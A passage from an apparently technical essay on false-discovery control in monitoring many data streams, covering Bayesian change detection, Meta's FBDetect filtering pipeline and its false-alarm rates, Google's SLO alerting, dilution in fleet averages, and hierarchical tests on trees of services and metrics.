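All the rules so far treat the change times as unknown. Bayesian procedures start from a prior, a probability distribution for when each stream will change. They combine it with the readings to calculate the probability that a stream has already changed.

Chen and colleagues' rule ranks streams by this probability and applies thresholds like those of BH. It adapts the extension of BH to sequential tests in Bartroff and Song's *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (2013). Chen and colleagues assume independent streams and known distributions before and after a change. They applied the rule to simulated radio channels that other devices may use until the licensed user starts transmitting. Slow detection causes interference, while a false alarm leaves a free channel unused.

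Lu, Chen and Li (2022) give a more general framework in *Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures*. The operator chooses both the error to limit and the benefit to maximize. One version declares as many streams changed as possible while keeping the average probability that these streams are unchanged at or below the target.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared both procedures with their own, the BH-type e-detector rule. The prior gave each stream a 50% chance of never changing, and streams that did change did so after 100 steps on average. When the simulated data followed this prior, the rule of Lu and colleagues made its first report about 26 steps after the earliest change, with an FDR of 3.8%. The rule of Chen and colleagues took 49 steps, and the e-detector rule took 53.

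The advantage disappeared when the data did not follow the prior. The table gives the FDR of the first report in three such settings, with a 5% target. It includes a version of Gandy and Lau's method that divides the target by the 400 steps, which makes the method safe to use at the first alarm.

| Method | No changes | 50 streams change at step 101 | 50 streams change at step 251 |
|---|---|---|---|
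| BH-type e-detector rule | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Gandy and Lau, fixed-time target | 90.6% | 62.0% | 81.6% |
| Gandy and Lau, target divided by 400 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | 94.9% | 69.5% | 91.9% |

The 94.9% is consistent with the theory because the guarantee of Lu and colleagues is an average over the prior. Under this prior, the chance that none of the 100 streams ever changes is one in 2¹⁰⁰, so a healthy system has practically no weight in the average, even though it is the normal state of most server fleets. An operator with good incident records could choose a far more realistic prior, but would still depend on the future resembling those records.

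The rule of Chen and colleagues was much safer with the same prior because it requires more evidence. To flag a single stream out of 100, it requires the probability that the stream is unchanged to be at most 0.05%, while the rule of Lu and colleagues allows up to 5%. Because the prior makes new changes less likely as time goes on, its first report came about 27 steps after a change at step 101 but 33 steps after a change at step 251. The BH-type e-detector rule took 29 steps in both cases. Gandy and Lau's method with the divided target was also safe but took 38 or 39 steps.

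### After the first report

The guarantee on error over patience covers one report, the set of streams that the rule flags at that moment. It doesn't cover a list of every stream flagged so far. On-call teams make many reports, and a server they repair and put back into service may fail again, but Dandapanthula and Ramdas allow only one change per stream. They say that extending the guarantee to repeated changes, or to the permanent removal of flagged streams, would require accounting for errors that build up over successive decisions.

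A simple workaround is to restart every detector each week, with a new 5% limit on the chance of any false report across the fleet, and count only the first report of the week. A fleet that stayed healthy all year would average at most 2.6 weeks with a false report. The guarantee would not cover later reports in the same week, and each restart would discard the evidence accumulated on any fault that had just begun.

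Other methods, including both Bayesian procedures, permanently remove a stream once they declare a change. The method in *Compound sequential change-point detection in parallel data streams* (Chen and Li, 2023) does the same but limits a different error, the share of changed streams among those still in use. This suits standardized testing, where a test maker wants to retire leaked questions and cares more about keeping the share of leaked questions in the remaining pool low than about the share of retired questions that were sound.

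Gandy and Lau designed their CUSUM with hospitals in mind. A hospital cannot close whenever a chart signals, and its performance may improve or worsen several times. The CUSUM therefore keeps running after it crosses the threshold, with a ceiling on how high it can climb. In their example, the threshold is 5, the ceiling is 10, and a stream is abnormal from step 20 to step 60. The chart signals from step 33 to step 66. Without the ceiling, it would signal until step 86. A conventional chart that restarts at zero after each signal would signal four times, at steps 33, 37, 49 and 56, and would not show when the problem ended.

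Gandy and Lau's FDR guarantee uses a lenient definition of a false alarm. A signal is false only if the stream has been normal since its chart was last at zero, so the signals from step 61 to step 66 in the example don't count as false. They would have preferred to count every signal on a currently normal stream as false, but their method does not control the FDR under that definition. Du and Wen, in *False Discovery Rate Approach to Dynamic Change Detection*, also treat streams that switch between normal and abnormal, with a procedure that balances detecting new problems against detecting recoveries.

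## Meta's filtering of millions of change points

Meta keeps false alarms down without formally limiting the FDR. Its monitoring system, FBDetect, watches about 800,000 streams from hundreds of services for performance regressions. A regression is a lasting decline in performance, such as higher processor use or slower response times, usually caused by a change to code or settings. A sensitive statistical test first flags millions of possible changes a month (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *FBDetect*). A chain of filters then discards or merges nearly all of them before any developer gets a ticket.

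Meta looks for regressions as small as 0.005% because it has millions of servers. On one of its platforms, about 80 regressions a year raise processor use by only 0.005% to 0.01%, but together they would waste around 4,000 servers if unnoticed. *A real-time framework for detecting efficiency regressions in a globally distributed codebase* (2018) already listed high precision as a requirement for an earlier system at Facebook, because thousands of false positives would otherwise overwhelm the repair queue.

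### A 1% test on 800,000 streams

FrontFaaS, Meta's platform for PHP code, runs on more than half a million servers, and its developers make thousands of code changes every working day. FBDetect scans FrontFaaS's streams for the smallest regressions every two hours. Each scan compares four hours of readings with the ten days before them, then uses another six hours to check whether a change lasts. A separate scan every 30 minutes looks for regressions of at least 3% and skips the six-hour check.

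FBDetect first uses CUSUM and a second standard algorithm to find a stream's most likely change point, the moment that best divides the stream into two parts with different averages. It then tests the hypothesis that the average never changed. If the p-value is below 0.01, the change point goes on to the filters.

If FBDetect applied this test to 800,000 unchanged streams every two hours, it would raise 8,000 false alarms per scan, or 96,000 a day, even if the test were exact. The real rate is probably higher, because picking the moment at which the averages differ most amounts to testing many moments, and Yoon and colleagues do not describe a correction for that.

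### Measuring single subroutines

A service's total processor use fluctuates so much that an increase of 0.005% is practically invisible. FBDetect therefore monitors subroutines, the named blocks of code that make up a program. Software on each server periodically records which subroutines are running. If a subroutine appears in 8 of 100 samples, FBDetect estimates that it uses 8% of processor time.

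Measuring each subroutine separately multiplies the number of tests, but it makes small regressions much easier to detect. Suppose a program consists of *k* independent subroutines that all vary equally. Their variances add, so each subroutine has 1/*k* of the program's variance and 1/√*k* of its standard deviation. A regression of a given size in one subroutine is therefore √*k* times as large relative to the noise. The Bonferroni correction for *k* tests raises the detection threshold, but only roughly in proportion to the square root of log *k*.

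| Subroutines *k* | Reduction in standard deviation | Limits for a 1% chance of any false alarm (standard deviations) | Smallest detectable regression, relative to the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.6 | 1 |
| 100 | 10-fold | 3.9 | 1/7 |
| 1,000 | 32-fold | 4.4 | 1/18 |
| 12,048 | 110-fold | 4.9 | 1/57 |

The last row uses Yoon and colleagues' estimate of *k* for one of Meta's platforms. The limits grow by less than a factor of two, while the noise falls 110-fold. As the researchers acknowledge, real subroutines are neither independent nor equally variable, so the actual gain will differ. In their simulation with 1,000 subroutines, a tiny regression became visible with data from 50,000 servers instead of 50 million.

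*Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025), an extended journal version of the work, describes a code change in production that raised processor use by about 0.008%. That increase would be very hard to see in the total, but the affected subroutine had previously used only 0.005%, so its share more than doubled.

With this much data, random sampling error hardly matters for a typical subroutine. Half a million servers, each sampled once a minute, provide 120 million samples in four hours. A subroutine with a share of 0.0083%, the median on the platform in the last row of the table, would appear in about 10,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 100. A regression of 0.005% would add 6,000 appearances, or 60 standard deviations if the samples are independent. Both this regression and a harmless fluctuation a tenth of its size would exceed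 even the strictest limit in the table.

The gain depends on the regression being concentrated in a few subroutines. If an operating-system update slowed every subroutine equally, each would keep the same share of processor time, and FBDetect would have to detect the problem through another metric, such as throughput. Averaging over a whole fleet is better suited to uniform slowdowns like this.

### From 3.96 million change points to 210

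The table follows one month of change points on FrontFaaS through the filters, with the counts from the journal version.

| Step | Effect | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| First test | – | 3.96 million |
| Went-away filter | discards temporary changes | 10,850 |
| Seasonality filter | discards daily and other regular patterns | 8,460 |
| Size threshold | discards changes too small to matter | 5,150 |
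| Overlap merger | merges repeated detections of one change | 4,600 |
| First clustering | merges related streams of the same metric | 1,120 |
| Cost-shift filter | discards costs moved between subroutines | 650 |
| Second clustering | merges across metrics and time windows | 210 |

The went-away filter makes the largest reduction, cutting the number of change points 365-fold. It is based on the assumption that a disturbance ends within hours, while a real regression lasts until someone fixes it. The engineers needed three attempts to get it right. Their first version looked for a fall that cancelled the rise, but a brief dip after a real regression could make it discard the regression. The second looked for a downward trend and compared the latest readings with an earlier period. It failed whenever that earlier period contained a spike, because the regression then looked normal.

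The current version divides the range of values into 20 bands and ignores any band that holds less than 3% of the readings, so a short spike in the past no longer counts as normal. It keeps a change if most of the new readings fall outside the usual bands. Otherwise, it keeps the change only if the increase is large compared with the stream's history, forms a lasting trend and is still present in the latest readings.

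The seasonality filter splits a stream into a repeating pattern, a trend and a remainder, removes the pattern, and checks whether a large enough difference is left. This relies on regular patterns repeating closely enough to be subtracted. Ten days of history contain ten daily cycles but little more than one weekly cycle, so the filter has much less evidence of weekly patterns. The size threshold drops changes below 0.005%, whether or not they are due to chance, because they are judged not worth a developer's time.

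Cost shifts come from measuring subroutines separately. If a developer moves code from one subroutine to another, the second one's share of processor time rises although the program does no more work. The filter adds up the processor time of a group of subroutines between which code is likely to move, such as those in the same class (a unit of related code) or those changed in the same commit. If the total has hardly changed, the filter discards the alert. This works only if the group includes both subroutines and is small enough for a real increase to show. In a group that uses 20% of all processor time, ordinary daily variation would hide a change of 0.005%.

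The three merging steps differ from the other steps because the alerts they remove can all be true. FBDetect counts the time spent in a subroutine towards every subroutine that called it, so one slow piece of code can set off alerts on dozens of streams. The overlap merger combines detections of the same change in successive scans. The clustering steps then group alerts with similar names, timing, shapes and suspected code changes, on the assumption that they have one cause. The first clustering is fast and approximate. The second compares alerts in pairs and can match, for example, a rise in processor use with a drop in throughput. FBDetect picks one representative alert from each group in the first clustering, mainly by size, to show to developers.

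On FrontFaaS, the filters that discard alerts cut the number of change points about 1,300-fold, and merging cuts it by another factor of 14, leaving one report for every 18,857 change points. Each report represents about 14 change points on average, so the other 18,856 were not necessarily all false. Merging can also hide a second regression that resembles the first, and neither paper measures how often this happens.

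### Why a stricter test would not replace the filters

Bonferroni and BH deal only with alarms caused by chance, and most of the change points that FBDetect discards probably have other causes. Yoon and colleagues list server failures, maintenance, load spikes, software updates and traffic moving between data centres. These events shift a stream's average for a few minutes or hours, often with extremely small p-values, so a stricter cutoff would discard many small, lasting regressions before it removed these temporary shifts. Overdispersion caused a similar problem for the English hospital regulator.

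Formal corrections also need accurate p-values, which are hard to get in a data centre. ServiceLab, a companion system described by Wang and colleagues, tests code before release by comparing the old and new versions on similar machines. As a check, it regularly compares a version with itself, so every significant difference is a false alarm. Across 6,783 metrics, the median false-alarm rate was 0.6%, but for a tenth of the metrics it was 40% or more, and for the worst 1% it was at least 64%. BH would give no useful guarantee with p-values this inaccurate.

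No formula connects the filters' settings to the share of false reports. If Meta changed the number of bands from 20 to 30, or if maintenance jobs began to last longer, that share could rise without any warning from the system. Engineers can find out only by checking a sample of reports.

### How many reports are false

FBDetect reported 217 regressions on FrontFaaS in the month that Yoon and colleagues studied. That is close to the combined total of the 210 in the table and the 12 from a separate search for gradual slowdowns. Developers explicitly judged only 70 of the 217, calling 49 true and 21 (30%) false. They marked another 123 as resolved without recording whether the regression was real, and took no action on the remaining 24.

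The 30% false-alarm rate may not apply to all 217 reports, because developers chose which ones to judge. A developer annoyed by a false alarm might be more likely to label it, while one who fixed a real problem might just close the ticket. But someone who found nothing wrong might also close it without comment. The share of false alarms among all the reports could be anywhere from 10%, if every unjudged report was true, to 77%, if every one was false.

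Developers confirmed the cause that FBDetect had suggested for 24 of the resolved tickets, and counting those as true lowers the false share from 30% to 22%. Other regressions disappeared without any record of a fix, so some may have been temporary disturbances that outlasted the six-hour wait. The 2024 paper assumed that the 30% held for all 217 reports and calculated that a developer would have to investigate a false report only once every 13 years. The journal version omits this calculation.

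A better estimate comes from another part of the evaluation, where the researchers manually analysed a random sample of 107 streams with reported regressions. They judged 31 of them false, or 29%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The journal version also draws on tickets that developers had labelled clearly and on AutoLabeler, a tool that uses a small language model to classify tickets from developers' comments.

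| Reports judged | Judged by | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 217 on FrontFaaS | developers | 30% |
| 107 streams chosen at random | researchers | 29% |
| 1,147 tickets in the three largest categories | developers | 38% (cost shifts only) |
| 383 of 1,278 unclassified tickets | AutoLabeler | 22% |

The last two rows are less reliable. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 1,147 tickets. AutoLabeler gave a definite verdict on fewer than a third of its tickets and filed another 516 as resolved because the regression had gone away. When the researchers checked its verdicts against developers' labels, it was right about 97% of the tickets it called cost shifts, compared with about 80% for the two categories of true regressions. Still, all four estimates lie between 22% and 38%, so it is reasonable to assume that roughly 30% of reports are false.

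"False" here covers more than alerts on unchanged streams. Of the 21 false reports on FrontFaaS, 15 were cost shifts that the filter had missed, one was a duplicate, one was a temporary spike, and four had miscellaneous causes. At most a handful could be due to chance. The sizes of the false reports support this. Chance alarms should cluster just above the smallest size that FBDetect reports. But the median false report was larger than the median true one (0.062% versus 0.048%), and the largest reported regression, at 15%, was false.

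Tens of thousands of developers share the tickets on FrontFaaS, so each gets one only about every four years. If a single team handled all 217 tickets a month and 30% were false, it would have to investigate about 65 false ones.

### Looking for missed regressions

Filters this aggressive could also discard real regressions. To check, Yoon and colleagues reviewed all four performance incidents recorded on FrontFaaS in 2023. FBDetect had caught two of them, but developers did not act in time. In the third, a developer had not connected the affected metric to FBDetect, and the fourth was a capacity problem unrelated to any code or configuration change. A search of all Meta's site incidents over three years found one caused by the filters. The cost-shift filter had wrongly discarded a regression, and 0.015% of a large service's requests failed as a result.

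This is good evidence that FBDetect rarely misses anything big enough to cause an incident. It is weak evidence of how well FBDetect catches the tiny regressions it was built to find, because a missed slowdown of 0.005% would not cause an incident and developers would be unlikely to notice it. The researchers acknowledge this. A more direct test would be to add artificial regressions of known size to recorded data and count how many pass the filters. ServiceLab's engineers do this routinely with their own system, but neither paper reports such a test of FBDetect.

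### The comparison with Yahoo's EGADS

Yoon and colleagues also compared FBDetect with EGADS, a collection of anomaly-detection algorithms from Yahoo. They used the 107 randomly chosen streams with reports, of which 76 had true regressions, and about 35,000 streams on which FBDetect had reported nothing. FBDetect made 31 false reports among some 35,000 unchanged streams, a false-alarm rate of 0.09%.

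An algorithm with a false-alarm rate of 2% would raise about 700 false alarms across 35,000 streams, so even if it caught all 76 regressions, 90% of its alerts would be false. By the precision formula in the first section, at least half the alerts are true only if the false-alarm rate is no higher than about 0.2%, roughly the share of streams with a regression.

The researchers set 2% as the highest acceptable rate, since developers would stop trusting a tool if more than 90% of their investigations found no real regression. They adjusted the sensitivity of three EGADS algorithms, and only one could meet this limit. At that setting, it missed 84% of the 76 true regressions and found about 12. With 700 false alarms, about 98% of its alerts would be false.

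The comparison favours FBDetect in two ways. The researchers assumed it had missed nothing, so they counted any real regression that EGADS found in the 35,000 other streams as a false alarm. They also chose the 76 true regressions from FBDetect's own reports, so its detection rate was 100% by construction. But a few missed regressions among 35,000 streams would barely change EGADS's false-alarm rate, and the gap between the systems is large. EGADS probably does worse because it has no equivalent of the went-away filter, so a threshold high enough to exclude temporary disturbances also excludes small regressions.

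### AI agents that investigate regressions

By April 2026, FBDetect was catching thousands of regressions a week, and AI agents were helping to deal with them. Meta (2026) describes an agent called AI Regression Solver, which starts once FBDetect has traced a regression to a code change. The agent looks up the affected subroutines and the lines that changed, then drafts a fix using instructions based on senior engineers' experience. For example, if extra logging caused the slowdown, the fix may be to log a smaller sample of events. The agent sends the fix for review to the developer who wrote the original change. According to the post, automated diagnosis can reduce about ten hours of investigation to about 30 minutes.

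Faster investigation should make a higher false-alarm rate tolerable. If 30% of reports are false and each report takes ten hours to investigate, developers spend about 14 hours per true regression. At 30 minutes per report, they could investigate about 29 reports in the same 14 hours, so they would spend no more time per true regression even if 28 of the 29 were false. Meta could then loosen its filters considerably and perhaps catch regressions that the filters now discard.

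The calculation leaves out the developers who have to review the proposed fixes. Suppose the agent recognises 95% of false reports and drafts fixes for the rest. With 28 false reports for each true one, developers would still receive about 1.4 unnecessary fixes for every useful one. Some of these could do harm, such as reducing logging to fix a slowdown that never happened. Automated triage therefore allows more false alarms to reach the agent, but not many more to reach developers. Meta's post does not say whether the agent rejects any false reports, and it gives neither a false-alarm rate nor the share of proposed fixes that developers accept.

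Developers' trust also limits how many false alarms are tolerable. In Wang and colleagues' experience with ServiceLab, developers who often get false tickets start to ignore all tickets. The researchers looked at 482 cases in which developers had ignored a ServiceLab warning and released the code, after which FBDetect reported a regression from the same change. The developers were right to ignore the warning in 220 cases, mostly because of problems such as cost shifts, but the regression was real in the other 262.

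## Alerting on groups before their members

FBDetect tests each stream first and merges related alerts afterwards. An operator can instead test a whole service, region or fleet first and examine its members only if the group looks abnormal. A fleet of 10,000 machines then needs one check a minute instead of 10,000. If the operator accepts one false page a week, the alert limits narrow from 5.7 standard deviations to 3.9. However, a fault in a few machines may hardly change the group's figure.

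### Google's alerts for whole services

*Practical Alerting*, a chapter in Google's book on running large services reliably, calls alerts for single-machine failures unacceptable at Google's scale because the data are "too noisy to be actionable". It advises engineers to alert on objectives for the whole service and keep the detailed data for tracing faults. Another chapter, *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, warns that people who get too many pages start to skim or ignore them, including pages about real problems.

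*Practical Alerting* works through an example with five web servers. The monitoring software adds up the errors on all five and divides by the total number of requests. One server fails 0.4 of its 0.9 requests per second, and two others each fail 0.1 requests per second. The cluster therefore fails 0.6 of its 4 requests per second, or 15%. The rule sends a page if, for two minutes, more than 1% of requests fail and there is more than one error per second. The second condition isn't met, so nobody gets a page, although one server is failing about 44% of its requests.

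Google's *Alerting on SLOs* bases alerts on a service-level objective (SLO), such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The 0.1% that may fail is the error budget. It recommends starting with a page if the service uses 2% of the budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and a ticket if it uses 10% in three days. For this objective, the three rules correspond to error rates of 1.44%, 0.6% and 0.1%.

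Suppose the service runs on 10,000 machines that share requests equally, and users' software does not retry failed requests. About 144 machines then have to fail completely to trigger the one-hour rule, 60 to trigger the six-hour rule and ten to produce a ticket. A single dead machine adds 0.01 percentage points to the error rate and triggers none of them. Operators usually want this, because users barely notice one dead machine in 10,000, but it is a problem if one customer's data are all on that machine.

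The size of the group also matters. If a service gets ten requests an hour, one failed request uses 13.9% of the month's error budget and triggers a page. Google suggests combining related small services, which reduces false positives, but warns that the complete failure of one service may then not count as significant. With ten such services combined, one failed request gives an hourly error rate of only 1% and doesn't trigger a page, while the complete failure of one service gives a rate of 10% and still does. With 100 combined, the complete failure of one gives a rate of only 1%, so the one-hour rule doesn't fire and the six-hour rule takes about 3.6 hours to fire. Google therefore advises combining services that are likely to fail together, such as those that share a database.

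### What an average hides

The loss of signal in a group average is called dilution. Suppose again that readings on 10,000 machines are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one. The standard error of their average, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. If *k* of *n* machines shift by μ standard deviations, the average moves by

*k*μ/√*n* standard errors

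The table compares one limit on the average with a separate limit on each machine. Each approach allows one false page a week for the whole fleet.

| Change in one minute's readings | Movement of the average (standard errors) | Chance that the average crosses 3.9 | Chance that any machine crosses 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 machines rise by 0.1 | 10 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 30 machines rise by 3 | 0.9 | 0.1% | 10% |
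| One machine rises by 10 | 0.1 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The rise of 0.1 is easy to see in the average but very hard to see on single machines. Even with limits at three standard deviations, the number of machines outside them would only go from about 27 to 28. The rise of 10 on one machine shows clearly on that machine's chart but barely changes the average. Neither the average nor the individual charts are likely to reveal the change in the middle row.

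Atlassian encountered dilution in Jira Cloud, its project management software. The product has millions of tenants, which are customer organisations with their own data and settings. Around the end of October 2025, engineers began switching on a change that made a network call on every database query. The change slowed two operations considerably for some tenants but had little or no effect on the rest, so it barely showed in combined metrics. If response times were averaged across 10,000 equally busy tenants, doubling them for 20 tenants would raise the average by only 0.2%.

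Atlassian caught the slowdown on 20 of its biggest customers because it also monitors each tenant separately. Each day, for every combination of tenant and operation, the system calculates the response time that 90% of requests stay below and compares it with the same tenant's history. It first excludes any user who generates more than 10% of the traffic, since one person's burst of activity had caused many false signals. It then groups similar regressions and alerts the team responsible. An AI agent traced this regression to the change, which engineers switched off within hours, before the affected customers noticed.

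A single fixed limit for all tenants would not have worked, because tenants that are always slow would set it off constantly and a fast tenant could get much slower without reaching it. Comparing each tenant with its own past solves this but brings back the multiple-comparisons problem. With 10,000 tenants and ten operations, limits at three standard deviations above the mean would produce about 135 false alarms a day before grouping, even if the daily figures followed a bell curve. Atlassian reports that the system helped catch more than eight regressions in a few months, but not how many of its alerts were false.

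### How correlation limits an average

The average's great sensitivity to small, widespread changes depends on the machines being independent. If every pair of machines has correlation ρ, the standard error of the average is

√[(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*]

For 10,000 machines with a correlation of just 0.01 between them, the standard error of the average is about 0.1, compared with 0.01 if they were independent. A rise of 0.1 on every machine then moves the average by one standard error instead of ten, so it looks like an ordinary fluctuation. A correlation this small would be hard to notice on a plot of any two machines.

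Adding more machines hardly improves the precision of the average, because as *n* grows the standard error falls toward √ρ, which is 0.1 here, but never below it. The average of the 10,000 correlated machines is as precise as that of 99 independent ones. Going from 100 machines to 10,000 reduces the standard error by only 29%, compared with 90% if they were independent.

Overlooking the correlation also causes far too many false alarms. Limits set at three standard errors, calculated as if the machines were independent, are only 0.3 actual standard errors from the centre, so the average of a healthy fleet would fall outside them about 77% of the time. The hospital regulator's overdispersion had the same effect on a smaller scale.

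When all pairs of machines are equally correlated, the plain average is already the best statistic for detecting a uniform shift, so reweighting the machines can't recover the lost signal. The remedy is again to model the shared variation and monitor what is left, for example by predicting processor load from the number of requests. Subtracting the fleet's own average would also remove the shared variation, along with any fault that affects every machine equally.

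### Between the sum and the maximum

An average combines all the readings, so it reacts to many small changes, while separate limits react to the largest reading. Most faults affect some machines but not all, and several methods are designed to detect such faults.

The simplest method is to count how many members signal. In *At Scale*, a chapter on managing large sets of alerts, Ligus describes combining several monitors into one alarm that goes off when any, all, or a given number of them signal. Suppose 100 independent machines have limits at three standard deviations. At each check, there is a 24% chance that at least one healthy machine is outside its limits. Requiring at least three machines reduces the chance of a false alarm to 0.26%, about the same as for a single machine with the same limits. But the alarm will then usually miss a fault confined to one or two machines, and correlated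 machines will cross their limits together more often than this calculation predicts.

Counting requires a cutoff for individual readings, and the best cutoff depends on the fault. Higher criticism, which the statisticians David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed in 2004 from an idea of John Tukey's, uses every possible cutoff. For each one, it counts the readings beyond the cutoff, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides by the standard deviation the count would have by chance alone. The largest result is the test statistic.

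Suppose readings on 30 of the 10,000 machines rise by three standard deviations. Chance alone puts about 2.3 readings above a cutoff of 3.5, and the affected machines add about nine, which is six standard deviations more than the count expected by chance. If readings on all the machines rise by only 0.1 standard deviations, the best cutoff is the old average. About 5,400 readings then exceed it instead of 5,000, an excess of eight standard deviations. Because higher criticism tries many cutoffs, it can detect both changes without being told in advance which to expect. Its alarm threshold has to allow for the number of cutoffs tried, and it needs accurate p-values, especially at extreme cutoffs, where chance should produce almost no readings.

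These methods use one round of readings. For lasting faults, other methods combine evidence across streams and over time. Halme and Koivunen describe SUM-CUSUM, which runs a CUSUM on each stream and raises an alarm when the sum of their totals crosses a threshold. It takes little computation and works well even if the affected streams change at different times. With many healthy streams, however, their small random totals add up and can hide a few real changes. Testing every possible set of affected streams would avoid this, but 100 streams have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, which is too many to test.

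Xie and Siegmund's method assumes that each stream has a probability *p* of being affected. For each stream it calculates ℓ, the logarithm of how much better a shift explains the recent readings than no shift does. It then adds up

log(1 − *p* + *p*e^ℓ)

over all streams. With *p* at 0.1, an ℓ of 1 counts as only 0.16, while an ℓ of 10 counts as 7.7. The formula thus suppresses weak evidence, which is probably noise, and keeps most of the strong evidence. Suppose one of 100 streams has an ℓ of 10 and the rest are healthy. In a plain sum of the ℓ values, it stands out from the noise by about 1.4 standard deviations. After the transformation, it stands out by 2.8. Chan's method also reduces the weight of weak evidence, according to whether a signal of that strength would be reliably detectable with the readings collected so far.

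Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 simulated streams of normally distributed readings, with thresholds that gave an average run length of about 1,000. A change at step 100 affected 1, 25, 50 or all 100 streams. They scaled the shifts so that the total evidence per reading stayed the same. A single affected stream moved by a full standard deviation, but when all 100 were affected, each typically moved by about a tenth of one.

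When one stream changed, the methods of Xie and Siegmund and of Chan had the shortest delays, along with OCD, which ignores streams whose evidence is below a threshold. As the change spread to more streams, their lead shrank and a CUSUM that uses James-Stein estimates, which pull the estimated shifts of all streams towards zero, became more effective. The two remaining methods, which estimate each shift without assuming that few or many streams are affected, performed about equally well however many streams changed. Both specialised approaches detected changes substantially faster than the standard method in the conditions that suited them.

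The comparison did not include SUM-CUSUM, higher criticism or a plain average. Even with all 100 streams affected, the average would have captured only about 45% of the available signal, measured in standard errors, because about 31% of the simulated shifts were downwards and partly cancelled the rest. An operator who expects a fault to push every machine the same way has a much better case for averaging than this simulation suggests.

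### Testing down a tree

A detector for the whole group can raise an alarm sooner than the rules of Dandapanthula and Ramdas, but it doesn't show an engineer where to look. One solution is to arrange the tests in a tree, with the fleet at the top, then services, then metrics. The operator tests a branch only if the test above it raises an alarm.

*Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order* (2026) gives the simplest reason for this. If the test at the top has a 5% chance of a false alarm and testing stops whenever it finds nothing, a completely healthy fleet has at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, however many metrics are below it. But this protection ends as soon as there is a real fault. If one of 100 services breaks, the top test detects it, and the operator then tests the other 99 at 5% each, about five will raise false alarms.

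Yekutieli's *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology* (2008) extended FDR control to trees. The limit on the FDR depends on which discoveries the operator counts. One choice is to count only the most detailed findings on each branch, such as an abnormal metric, or an abnormal service in which no metric stands out. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) reports that the FDR for these findings is at most 2*Dqδ* under independence, where *D* is the depth of the tree, *q* is the level of each test and *δ* is a constant that is usually near 1 and never above 1.44. If the tree has services on one level and metrics on the next, limiting the FDR to 10% means running each test at about 2.5%.

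Under the procedure in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (Benjamini and Bogomolov, 2011), if the operator selects *R* of *m* services for a closer look, the tests within each selected service must run at level *qR*/*m* instead of *q*, so selecting fewer services makes those tests stricter.

To select services, the operator needs a p-value for each one. *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) uses Simes's method, which is closely related to BH. For a service with *k* metrics, the method sorts their p-values, multiplies the *j*-th smallest by *k*/*j* and takes the lowest result as the service's p-value.

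Suppose a company has 100 services with 100 metrics each, and one service breaks in 30 metrics. The target is 5%, and the 30 broken metrics all have p-values of 0.00015 or less. The procedure has three steps:

1. The Simes p-value of the broken service is at most 0.00015 × 100/30 = 0.0005. BH applied to the 100 services has a limit of 0.05/100 = 0.0005 for a lone service, so it selects this one.
2. One service out of 100 is selected, so BH within it runs at 0.05 × 1/100 = 0.0005.
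3. With 30 abnormal metrics out of 100, the BH cutoff within the service is 30 × 0.0005/100 = 0.00015.

Applying BH directly to all 10,000 metrics also gives a cutoff of 0.00015 (30 × 0.05/10,000), so the tree is no better at finding the broken metrics.

The tree produces far fewer false pages for other services. At a cutoff of 0.00015, direct BH also flags about 1.5 of the 9,970 healthy metrics. These make up less than 5% of the flagged metrics, within BH's target, but nearly all of them belong to other services. If every service with a flagged metric gets a page, about 1.5 out of 2.5 pages are false, or 60%. In the tree, a second service needs a Simes p-value of at most 0.001 to trigger a page. If the other 99 services are healthy, the chance that any of them meets this threshold is only about 10%, so the operator usually gets one page, with the 30 metrics attached.

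The tree is slower to detect a second, isolated fault. If one metric breaks in another service at the same time, direct BH flags it at a p-value of about 0.00015, because the 30 broken metrics have loosened the cutoff for every metric. The tree requires a p-value of 0.00001. For a normally distributed reading, this stricter cutoff raises the limits from about 3.8 to 4.4 standard deviations.

Benjamini and Bogomolov's guarantee limits the average share of false findings across the selected services, not the share in the combined list of metrics. They illustrate the difference with 40 selected groups. Thirty-six have one true finding each, and the other four have ten findings each, half of them false. The average share is 5%, but 20 of the 76 findings, or 26%, are false. The average is more useful if each service has its own team, since it describes what teams receive on average. The combined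 share is more useful for a central team that works through the whole list.

Their proofs cover services that are independent of each other, and also cover positive dependence if the tests within services use BH or Bonferroni. Bogomolov and colleagues extend the method to any number of levels. At each level, the target is multiplied by the share of branches selected above. They also provide a version for arbitrary dependence, though they believe many applications do not need it. In this example, that version divides the cutoff within the service by another 9.8.

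Dilution affects trees too, because the metrics in a branch are never tested if the branch's top test finds nothing. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* describes this as a problem for all hierarchical methods. The choice of group test determines which faults are detected. If every metric in a service rises by half a standard deviation, the average of its 100 metrics rises by five standard errors, but the Simes p-value will usually miss the change. Simes does detect a rise of five standard deviations in a single metric, which moves the average by only half a standard error. An operator can run both tests on each service, each at half the error level. With the average, an engineer may be paged about a service in which no single metric is abnormal enough to name.

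### Looking only at the worst group

The adjustment for selection is easy to forget because the tests inside a service look like an ordinary analysis of 100 metrics. Suppose that each morning an engineer opens the dashboard of the service with the lowest Simes p-value and runs BH on its metrics at 5%. On a healthy fleet, each service has a 5% chance of at least one false finding, and if any of the 100 services has one, so does the service with the lowest p-value. The engineer will therefore see a false finding on 99.4% of mornings. Running BH at the adjusted level of 0.05/100 reduces this to 4.9%.

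Benjamini and Bogomolov calculated the size of this bias for a less extreme rule, assuming all metrics are healthy. The rule selects every group with at least one p-value below 0.05, then applies the Bonferroni correction at 5% within each selected group without adjusting for the selection.

| Groups | Metrics per group | Share of groups selected | Average share of selected groups with a false finding |
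|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10% | 51% |
| 100 | 10 | 40% | 12% |
| 100 | 20 | 64% | 8% |
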